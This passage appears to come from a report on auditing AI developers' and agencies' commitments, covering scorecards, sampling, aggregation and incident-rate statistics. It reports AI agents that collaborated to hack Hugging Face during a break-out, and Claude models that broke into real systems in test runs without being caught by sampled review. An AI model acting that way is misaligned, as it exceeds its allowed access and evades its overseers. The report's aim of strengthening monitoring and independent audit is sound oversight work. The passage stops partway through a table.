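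| Purpose | Test the monitoring of internal AI agents | Investigate how agents behaved during the break-out |
| Access | Part of the live monitoring system | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries |
| Main limits | Covered only some of the monitoring | No chance to question the model involved; no direct access to infrastructure data |

The Anthropic assessment found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring, and the OpenAI assessment gave an independent account of how the agents worked together on the attack.

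OpenAI had too much material for three people to read in six days. Charnock and colleagues report that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The evaluators got the extra four days because OpenAI agreed to further visits, which a company that wanted a quick review could have refused. Those visits let them clear up questions and address limitations in earlier drafts.

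OpenAI also limited the period under review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the evaluators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the dates as 26 June to 13 July. In both cases, readers have to rely on OpenAI's own report for what the company did in the days after 13 July. The evaluators state that, apart from exceptions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Every audit report with redactions should include a statement like that, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the missing passages matter.

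Neither assessment checked the company against a list of its promises. Embedded evaluators could do that, and a permanent team would also avoid most of the problems of auditing after the fact, because it could record each decision as the company made it. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They want evaluators to control the text of the reports and developers to give reasons whenever they refuse access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed the company to hosting such a team with ongoing access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. Long stays could weaken evaluators' independence, and there may be too few qualified people to staff permanent teams at every large developer.

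A less intrusive arrangement combines questions with some access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. The companies also completed a questionnaire, which Charnock and colleagues say brought out information missing from public documents. Like the Brennan Center, METR depended on voluntary answers, but it asked much more detailed questions and could test the models itself.

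### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

Good access doesn't help much if reviewers don't recognise what they are seeing. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use automated hiring tools without a recent bias audit. Employers must also publish information about that audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, published an audit of that enforcement.

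The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32, they found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The Comptroller blamed the department's procedures. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

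Fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have broken the law, since one company can have several problems. The 32 also don't represent the city's employers, because the department took them from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified companies with published bias audits. Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer that wrongly decided it was exempt, and published nothing, could not have appeared in either review.

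If all 17 problems are real, the department caught about one in 17. A reviewer who recognised deviations that rarely could examine 59 randomly chosen systems, find nothing wrong, and still be unable to rule out a failure rate of 84%. With perfect detection, the same result would rule out any failure rate above 5%. An audit team can test its reviewers by having two people examine some of the same systems independently, or by slipping in a few files with known faults.

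The Comptroller's staff used a similar test on the city's complaints system. They phoned the public hotline and posed as people with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had received very few complaints, but because the hotline was so unreliable, the low number is almost no evidence of whether employers were complying.

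The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and promised to use interviews, system documentation and demonstrations of hiring tools as well as published audits. But it declined to investigate all the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found, so nobody has established how many of the 17 were actual violations.

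## Scoring compliance and adding up the scores

The ministry's auditor now has evidence on 160 systems. The auditor has to score each system on every control that applies to it, then combine the scores into an accurate result for the portfolio. Choices about how to score and combine can change the final figure by tens of percentage points. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators each in their study of the White House commitments. They published their scores and reasons, so readers can see how they made most of these choices.

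### Sixteen companies and 480 scores

Each of the eight commitments has between two and seven indicators, worded as closely as possible to the original text. For example, one commitment has four indicators: whether the company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced AI safety research, advanced privacy, and protected children.

The researchers gathered what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for anything they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. A company got 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

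On average, companies satisfied 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 (83.3%), and Apple, which had signed the commitments only that July, scored lowest, with four (13.3%). Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell the models. No company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams.

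The reported mean score varies between sources, so it is worth checking before quoting. It is 54% in the published paper's abstract, 53.3% in its text, 53% in the preprint's abstract and 52% on the journal's web page. The company scores listed in the text average 52.5% because Adobe's is given as 36.7%, almost certainly a misprint for 50%. The paper's averages for groups of companies are correct only if Adobe scored 50%, and with that correction the overall mean is 53.3%.

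The abstract gives an average score of 17% for the protection of model weights, while the text gives 22.9%. The abstract's figure is correct. Sixteen companies were each scored on three indicators, which makes 48 scores. Eleven companies got zero on all three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the top score of two out of three, so the other two companies must have passed one indicator each. That makes eight passes out of 48, or 16.7%. An average of 22.9% would need 11 passes, but five companies with at most two each can't have more than ten.

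### What a zero or a one means

A company that kept a promise without publishing any evidence scored zero. That is fair for the seven indicators on public reporting, where publishing nothing breaks the commitment, but the companies had not promised to publish evidence on the other seven commitments. Protecting model weights is the hardest case, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues concede this, but point out that at least one company satisfied each weight-security indicator publicly, so some disclosure must be possible. That is a good argument for disclosure, but weak evidence that the eleven companies with zeros left their weights unprotected.

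A score of 1 can be too generous. Meta passed the indicator on protecting children because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two American organisations that fight child abuse. However, the researchers note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The true compliance rate could therefore be higher or lower than 53.3%.

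Watermarking had the highest average, 92.2%, partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and could pass by default. Inflection got full marks, presumably for this reason, at about the time it told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system. An auditor should mark such items "not applicable" and leave them out of the total. If all eight of these companies passed all four watermarking indicators by default, removing those 32 passes would lower the overall rate only from 53.3% to 50% (224 of 448), but a company with 11 passes out of 30, four of them by default, would fall from 37% to 27% (7 of 26).

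Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers assessed only the company's flagship. They reasoned that the commitments focus on the most advanced models and that companies build most of their products on these models, but they acknowledge that others may also be in scope. This choice probably raises the companies' scores, because a flagship tends to have the best documentation. A company that red-teamed its flagship but not four other models covered by the commitment would still pass the indicator.

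### How often two scorers agree

Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p₀, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The paper doesn't report how often each scorer awarded a pass. If both did so at the final rate of 53.3%, they would both pass an item by chance 0.533² of the time and both fail it 0.467² of the time. Then pₑ is 0.502, and:

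κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

Wang and colleagues call their agreement substantial, but their kappa of 0.51 is moderate on a commonly used scale, where substantial means above 0.6. With two scorers, equal pass rates and this many items, kappa is practically the same as Krippendorff's alpha, so the result is also below the usual minimum of 0.667 for alpha.

The researchers blame vague commitments and uneven documentation for much of the disagreement. They discussed the 117 disputed items as a group until they agreed, refining their criteria as they went. This very likely made the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show that another team would have reached the same ones. The disputed items are 24% of the total, and settling them all in the companies' favour would have given a mean 24 points higher than settling them all against the companies.

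The ministry's auditor can limit this problem by testing the criteria on 20 systems, revising them, and freezing them before scoring the rest.

Raw agreement is especially misleading when most systems pass. Two scorers who each passed 95% of systems at random would agree 90.5% of the time and have a kappa of zero. Agreement on the deviations is more informative. Suppose each scorer finds deviations in ten of 100 systems, and six of those systems are the same. They agree on 92 of the 100 systems, but on only six of the 14 that either flagged. If all 14 are real, the capture-recapture formula used for missing systems gives an estimate of 10 × 10 / 6, or about 17 systems with deviations. That includes about three that neither scorer found, and probably more if they tend to overlook the same ones.

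### Grades for companies and grades for promises

Several other projects grade AI companies on safety, and their results look comparable until one checks what each of them graded.

The Midas Project (2025) published a Seoul Commitment Tracker when the deadline for the Seoul promises passed in February 2025. Ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. That count measures compliance, but the tracker also gave letter grades that reflected the quality of the policies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Someone who sees only a low grade can't tell whether the company broke its promise or kept it with a poor policy.

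A narrower criterion, whether a company published a safety framework at all, gives a different compliance rate. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as it stood in late 2025, listed published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then. Six had published nothing, and IBM and Samsung had published documents that only partly fitted the description. Compliance was therefore 60%, or 70% if IBM and Samsung are included.

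Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 frameworks themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

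These scores cover only part of adequacy. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained the right kinds of commitment, without judging whether the planned processes would work or whether the company followed them. They note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual safety documentation, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Breaking that commitment did not lower xAI's score. A company could score well by promising a lot, even if it kept few of its promises. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 got favourable treatment.

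The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. One indicator concerns the Seoul commitments, while most of the others concern whether a company's practices are good enough. The institute assumes that companies' official reports are truthful and admits that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure.

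The reviewers could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute then averaged their grades for each area and averaged the six areas, so an area with four indicators counts as much as one with ten. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers agreed. OpenAI's average of 2.28 appears as a C in the results table but as a C+ in the text, because it is just below 2.3, the value of a C+.

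Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Their views don't make the grades wrong, but without fixed scoring weights or individual grades, nobody can test how much the choice of panel mattered. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers decide what safety controls to add. This objection has some force for indicators such as whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral, a Seoul signatory, had published no safety framework.

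| Study | What it scored | What it mainly measures | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Companies' own evidence on the White House commitments, to the end of 2024 | Compliance that outsiders can see | 80% | 67% |
| The Midas Project | Policies due under the Seoul commitments, February 2025 | Compliance and adequacy together | B- | Fell short on at least one part |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of safety frameworks, 2025 | Adequacy of the promises | 34% | 21% |
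| Future of Life Institute | Policies, practices, test results and incidents, to June 2026 | Mostly adequacy of the practices | C+ | D+ |

Anthropic's scores of 80% and 34% are compatible because they measure different things. The first concerns its promises to the White House, and the second concerns how its own framework compares with risk management in more mature industries, so an average of the two would be meaningless.

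### From ten controls to one portfolio

Suppose the ministry promised to apply ten controls to each of its 60 high-impact systems, and staff applied each control to 54 of them. The average score is then 90%. If failures on different controls are unrelated, the chance that a system passes all ten is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Only about 21 of the 60 systems would have everything the ministry promised. The average alone can't reveal this, because the same 60 failures, six on each control, could be spread in very different ways:

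| How the failures fall | Average score | Systems that pass everything |
|---|---|---|
| Every system fails exactly one control | 90% | 0 of 60 |
| Failures are unrelated | 90% | About 21 of 60 |
| Six systems fail all ten controls | 90% | 54 of 60 |

Which of these is most dangerous depends on what the controls do. If they are layers of defence against the same attack, a system with nine of them may be nearly as safe as one with ten, and the six systems with no controls need attention immediately. If each control prevents a different harm, a single gap can be enough to hurt someone, and every system in the first row has one. Failures often cluster, since a team that skips the assessment probably skips the testing too. The auditor should therefore publish how many systems failed none, one, two or more controls, alongside the average.

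The share of deployments that pass everything also depends on how finely the auditor divided the promises into controls. With 30 controls instead of ten, each passed independently 90% of the time, only about 4% of deployments would pass them all. This share is comparable between two audits only if both used the same list of controls.

### When the evidence does not settle the question

In the stratified sample, 18 of the 60 high-impact systems failed the criterion on annual error testing. Suppose staff admit that they skipped the test for eight of them, while for the other ten no record exists either way. Under the rule that Wang and colleagues used, all 18 score zero. A third score, "cannot be determined", keeps the two groups apart:

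| Treatment of the ten unclear systems | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Leave them out | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Count them as passes | 52 of 60 (87%) |

The evidence supports a range of 70% to 87%. The middle figure is probably too high, because people who forget to test may also forget to keep records.

A third score may give an organisation that expects to fail a reason to have no records. The auditor can remove most of this incentive by using the lowest figure as the headline and giving the range beside it, so that a missing record never improves the headline. If the ministry promised to keep test records and has none, it has broken that promise whether or not anyone ran the test.

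"Cannot be determined" also differs from "not applicable". The calculation leaves out a system that started in December and was not yet due for its annual test, but it includes a system whose test record was lost.

### Weights and worst cases

An unweighted average of indicators can still give some commitments more weight than others. In the White House study, each indicator counts equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, makes up 23% of a company's score, while rewards for outsiders who report flaws, with two, make up 7%. The number of phrases in the original text largely determined those shares. A company could fail every indicator on protecting model weights and still score 90%.

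Choosing weights deliberately is more honest but doesn't make them objective, and small changes can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues weighted four areas equally:

| | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Equal weights | Governance at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 33% |

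Anthropic leads because of its governance score. Giving governance half the weight of each other area would put OpenAI first on the same evidence. An auditor should set the weights before looking at any results, and afterwards test whether the main findings hold under other reasonable weights. If they don't, there is no clear winner.

Deployments can also be weighted, for example by how many decisions they make. Suppose the ministry's 12 unassessed systems make 60% of the decisions that come from high-impact systems. Staff then assessed 80% of the systems, but those systems make only 40% of the decisions. Both figures are correct, with the 80% measuring how often staff did what the ministry promised and the 40% how much of the ministry's work the assessments covered.

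Some failures are too serious to be averaged with other scores. If staff have no way to switch off a benefits system, it shouldn't get 90% overall just because it scored well on nine paperwork criteria. The auditor can treat the off switch as a gate, so that a system without one fails overall regardless of its other scores. The auditor should use few gates and choose them in advance, like the criteria.

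An audit should report the worst results beside the average for the same reason. In the White House study, the four indicators on information sharing average 53%. All 16 companies passed the indicator on joining a forum because they belong to a government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the one on sharing information with the government. Likewise, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ overall but a D+ for its preparations against existential risk, so a reader who cares mostly about that risk learns little from the overall grade.

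The auditor can publish the portfolio's weakest control and its lowest-scoring deployments. One mistaken zero barely affects the mean of 160 systems but can easily put the wrong system at the bottom, so a second person should rescore the lowest ones before publication. The other 270 systems on the list were not examined, and they may include one that is worse than any of the 160.

### Letting staff score first, as the World Bank does

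A small audit team can't score 430 systems on ten controls without help, and the people who run each system know it best. The World Bank has a similar problem, with hundreds of its development projects finishing each year. Its staff rate their own projects, and its Independent Evaluation Group then checks the ratings. The group covers every project that closes and completed 307 reviews in fiscal year 2025, according to its *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025).

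World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Guidance Manual for Independent Evaluation Group Validators* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. When a project closes, staff write a completion report and rate the project's outcome, the Bank's own performance and the quality of monitoring.
2. A reviewer from the evaluation group compares the report with the financing agreement, the original project plan and the Bank's strategy for the country.
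3. The reviewer interviews the last project leader, without revealing the proposed ratings, and assigns new ratings under the same criteria that staff used.
4. A senior evaluator reads the same documents and challenges the reviewer's draft, and a coordinator or manager checks it.
5. The regional director responsible for the project has ten working days to comment. The reviewer corrects any errors and explains any changes to the ratings.

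Much of this would suit an AI portfolio. The Bank judges each project mainly against the project's stated objectives, much as a compliance audit judges a deployment against a commitment, but it also asks whether the objectives were relevant, which is partly a question of adequacy. Staff and reviewers use the same criteria, so their ratings can be compared. The reviewer also rates the quality of the staff's report, so a team that did good work but documented it badly gets a good rating for the work and a poor one for the report, instead of a single mediocre rating.

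The reviewer works mostly from the staff's own evidence, which is a weakness. The manual distinguishes this validation from an independent evaluation, and reviewers aren't expected to look for evidence beyond the listed documents. If staff leave out a problem and the project leader doesn't mention it, the reviewer will probably miss it. The evaluation group therefore investigates some projects further. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Overall framework* describes field-based assessments, usually with site visits and interviews, for about 20% of the portfolio. For investments by the Bank's private-sector arm, staff evaluate a random 40% of mature projects instead of all of them, and the group validates those evaluations.

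The ministry could combine the two levels of checking. Suppose staff rate 390 of the 430 systems as fully compliant. The auditor reads all the files and accepts 360 of those ratings. The auditor then picks 72 of the 360 at random for a full examination, with logs and interviews, and finds that six don't comply. If the same share of all 360 fails, that is another 30 systems:

| Stage | Systems rated compliant | Compliance |
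|---|---|---|
| Staff's own ratings | 390 | 91% |
| After the auditor reads every file | 360 | 84% |
| After correcting for the full examinations | About 330 | 77% |

With only 72 full examinations, the last figure could be anywhere from about 69% to 81%. It also depends on the auditor having been right about the 70 systems already rated non-compliant, which a few extra examinations could test.

Staff have an incentive to rate themselves generously, though checking every file should limit this somewhat. They can also start to treat self-rating as paperwork. *Behind the Mirror*, a report on the World Bank Group's self-evaluation systems, found that staff mostly complied with the requirements but that almost nobody outside the evaluation group regularly used the results to learn. A ministry would probably get more honest ratings if it gave teams something useful in return, such as help with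 the control that most of them fail.

The Bank also has a way to compare one year with the next when the portfolio has changed. World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Concept Note Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2025* (2025) describes separating changes in ratings within groups of projects from changes in the mix of projects. The ministry's error tests show why this matters. Suppose that a year after the audit the ministry still has 430 systems, but 120 are now high-impact:

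| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact systems tested | 42 of 60 (70%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| Other systems tested | 333 of 370 (90%) | 285 of 310 (92%) |
| All systems tested | 375 of 430 (87%) | 375 of 430 (87%) |

The overall rate did not change, although staff did better with both groups. It would have risen to nearly 90% if the mix of systems had stayed as it was in the first year, but the share of high-impact systems grew, and staff test those less reliably.

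## Measuring harm across the whole portfolio

A portfolio can score well on compliance even if the people affected were harmed, because the score measures only what staff did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared 1,357 medical devices that use AI, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Most went through a procedure that requires only that a new device be substantially equivalent to an existing one. A manufacturer can meet that requirement without anyone checking whether patients do better.

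The ministry's auditor therefore needs to measure harm as well as compliance. A count of incidents isn't enough on its own. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that it mixes how readily people report harm, how much they use the systems, and how often using them causes harm. If incidents double, the systems may have become more dangerous, or the ministry may be using them twice as much.

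### Incidents divided by exposure

To separate use from danger, the auditor divides the number of incidents by the exposure:

incident rate = incidents / exposure

The framework defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, and uses chatbots as a test case. It estimates that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of those conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by two thirds, but the rate fell from 60% to 33%. An audit should report both the number and the rate, because total harm can grow even as the average conversation becomes safer.

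These estimates are rough. They assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and they take the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, so 60% and 33% are probably too high for ordinary conversations. If the error stayed about the same in both years, the trend is more reliable than the levels. Even so, the framework's calculation gives only a 59% chance that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

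The right measure of exposure depends on the harm. For self-harm incidents involving a chatbot, it is the number of conversations about self-harm. If auditors divided by all conversations, the rate would fall whenever people asked more about unrelated subjects, such as recipes, even if the chatbot handled self-harm no better.

For a benefits algorithm, the auditor can count decisions. Suppose the ministry's fraud system scores 100,000 claims in a year and the ministry suspends payment on 2,000 of them, 600 wrongly. Wrongful suspensions are then 0.6% of claims scored, or 30% of all suspensions. A claimant can use the first figure to judge how likely the system is to harm them, but a manager needs the second to decide whether to trust a suspension.

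Exposure is harder to measure for an autonomous agent, because one run may last a minute and another a day. Hours of work are usually a fairer measure than the number of runs. An agent in a sealed test machine has little chance to damage anything outside it, so the auditor should count only the hours in which the agent could reach real systems.

The auditor can compare different kinds of systems using system-years. A system that runs all year counts as one, and a system launched in July counts as half. This measure is crude because it gives a spelling checker the same weight as the fraud system, but the ministry can calculate it from its register.

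The auditor also has to decide what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this as unsolved, both for failures that recur and for harm spread over many people. The 600 wrong suspensions could be one incident or 600. The auditor can avoid choosing by publishing both the number of failures and the number of people affected. Definitions differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database includes them, while the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has happened.

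### A year without a severe incident

Suppose the ministry calls an incident severe if it kills someone or seriously damages their health. All 430 known systems ran for a full year, and the ministry recorded no severe incident. The wrong suspensions don't meet this definition, so the auditor reports them separately.

The underlying rate could still be above zero, because the ministry may have been lucky. If the true rate is r incidents per system-year and incidents happen independently, the chance of a year with none is e^(−430r). That chance falls to 5% when 430r is about 3, so:

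upper limit = 3 / 430 ≈ 0.7% a year

If n units of exposure produce no incidents, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. By the same rule, 59 clean cases in a discovery sample rule out a failure rate above about 5% with 95% confidence. For the ministry, a rate of 0.7% would mean three severe incidents in an average year.

This assumes that somebody would have noticed every severe incident. If the ministry would notice only 30% of them, its 430 system-years are worth only 129:

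upper limit = 3 / (0.30 × 430) ≈ 2.3% a year

That is ten severe incidents in an average year.

Both limits describe the underlying risk, but an auditor may also want to know how many severe incidents actually happened in the year under audit. With perfect detection, finding none means that none happened. With 30% detection, the chance of missing every incident is 5.8% if there were eight (0.7⁸) and 4.0% if there were nine. The auditor can therefore rule out nine or more with 95% confidence, but not eight.

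The 430 is also too generous, because most of those systems could hardly kill anyone. If only the 60 high-impact systems could, the limits are much higher:

| Exposure | Every severe incident noticed | 30% noticed |
|---|---|---|
| All 430 systems for a year | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| The 60 high-impact systems for a year | 5% | 17% |

An organisation could lower its published limit by adding harmless software to its register, so the auditor should also give a separate limit for high-impact systems. Faults in a shared model also make the limits less reliable.

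Waiting lowers the limit only slowly. Reaching 0.1% for the whole portfolio would take 3,000 system-years without a severe incident, or seven years at the ministry's present size, and the systems would have changed several times by then. One severe incident in the first year would raise the limit from 0.7% to 1.1%.

Near misses are more common than harms, so they provide evidence sooner. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries record near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The ministry could log each time a caseworker stops a wrong suspension before it takes effect. A rise in logged cases could mean worse software or more careful caseworkers, so the auditor would have to find out which.

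### Estimating how many incidents go unnoticed

The auditor could get the 30% figure by looking for incidents without using the ministry's log, for instance by reading court cases and phoning a random sample of claimants, and then checking how many of those incidents the log contains. Six out of 20 would give 30%. With only 20 incidents, the true share could be as low as 12%, which would raise the limit on severe incidents to nearly 6% a year. Most of the 20 would be minor, and staff probably notice severe incidents more often, so this check may underestimate the share of severe incidents that the log contains.

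Automatic alerts alone are not enough to measure harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. Those figures leave out incidents that went unnoticed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone can report. The auditor needs to survey users to find these harms, because incident logs will miss them.

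*Whose Risks Count?* compared incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Among 1,901 incidents with filings before and after, half involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed in either filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. The law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so the filings are a poor source for an audit of harm to the public.

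### When better detection looks like more harm

An organisation that improves its monitoring will find more incidents, and its record will seem to get worse. Suppose the ministry notices 12 incidents in one year and 18 in the next, after introducing a better complaints form:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents noticed | 12 | 18 |
| Share of incidents noticed | 30% | 60% |
| Estimated true number | 40 | 30 |

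Reported incidents rose by half while harm fell by a quarter. An auditor who looked only at reported incidents would punish the ministry for introducing the new form, and other ministries might decide not to introduce one.

Company statistics have the same problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, built an incident index partly from company disclosures, including the number of accounts Anthropic had banned. It warns that such figures reflect how much a company invests in detection. Bans can also prevent harm, so a rise in bans may be a good sign.

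The best remedy is to keep the method of detection fixed. The ministry could have the same team examine 500 randomly chosen decisions every year by the same rules, however many complaints it receives. If a better detector becomes available, the auditor can run it on both years' records and compare the results, provided the ministry has kept those records.

### A few large failures can outweigh many small ones

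The average incident rate can fall in a year when much more harm occurs. Suppose the ministry has 86 incidents in one year, each affecting five people. The next year it has 43, of which 42 affect five people each and one cuts off 600 people. The rate halves from 20 to 10 incidents per 100 system-years, even though the number of people harmed nearly doubles from 430 to 810.

The auditor should therefore report a separate rate for each level of severity and describe the worst incident individually. For the most severe level, the auditor may only be able to report an upper limit on the rate, but this is still better than counting severe incidents together with minor errors. A portfolio with many small errors and no recorded disaster may not have run long enough for one to occur.

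### What public incident databases can support

Public databases are the easiest source of incidents. The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December, up from 14,530 in the spring.

The monitor is larger mainly because software builds it from news reports, and because it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. One December entry was Elon Musk's warning that AI might cause human extinction. The software also groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a week later can become a second incident. *Whose Risks Count?* merged both databases with a third, removed duplicates and screened out reports in which no harm had occurred, leaving 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026.

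The AI Incident Database relies on people who submit reports, so its contents depend on what they read. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search older local coverage, and how a cluster of Kosovo incidents then entered the database between May and July. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, states that its counts can't be used to estimate how common failures are or which vendor is riskier, because vendors with good disclosure programmes are more visible.

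A database can still give a minimum count of harms. If it contains five well-documented cases of harm from a company's products, at least five occurred. An auditor can also search it for the names of the ministry's systems and suppliers to find leads, and use it to get ideas for what to test. But it has no denominator, so it can't supply a rate.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are one of the few areas where researchers can start from a full list of products. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched all 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared to the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had at least one recall. An incident database could have identified those 60, but not the 890 devices without a recall that are also needed to calculate the rate.

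The 6.3% is lower than a device's long-term risk, because some devices had been on the market for only a few months. Lee and colleagues corrected for this with a Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each point after clearance, the method calculates the share recalled among devices still under observation, then combines these shares over time. By this estimate, 3.4% of devices were recalled within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The ministry's auditor could use the same method to compare systems launched in different years.

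The 60 devices had 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of clearance. Recalls varied widely in size. Among devices with no reported clinical validation, the average recall covered 12,193 units, with a standard deviation of 82,405, so a few very large recalls must dominate the average.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm because a manufacturer may recall a device before it hurts anyone, and a careless manufacturer may never discover a fault in its device. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. But the companies may sell more units, which would give users more chances to find a fault, or they may look harder for faults. Lee and colleagues counted devices and time on the market but not patients or scans, so their study can't distinguish between these explanations.

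Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link. Of the 903 devices they followed up to August 2024, 43 had a recall, including 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other differences, such as whether the product included hardware, they estimated that a typical device's risk of recall in the first year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates are uncertain enough that there may be no difference.

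Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's database of adverse-event reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no matching problem in either source. Some matches may have failed because names differed, but an auditor who had relied on these sources would have overlooked about half of the recalled devices.

### Anthropic's search of its past test runs

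Anthropic had complete records of its own, so its search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems is a useful test of whether such records are enough to calculate an incident rate. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that before July 2026 it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. It knew of no such incidents then, but it would probably have missed them.

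The first review began on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI-driven search to save time. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across transcripts the search had missed and found the fourth incident in them.

The wider search first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents. Known incidents had risen from zero to four within weeks because Anthropic had searched more thoroughly, not because its models had become more dangerous.

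Several rates are possible:

| Calculation | Rate | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs in 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | Omits the fourth incident; four of the six runs repeated one test and attacked the same target |
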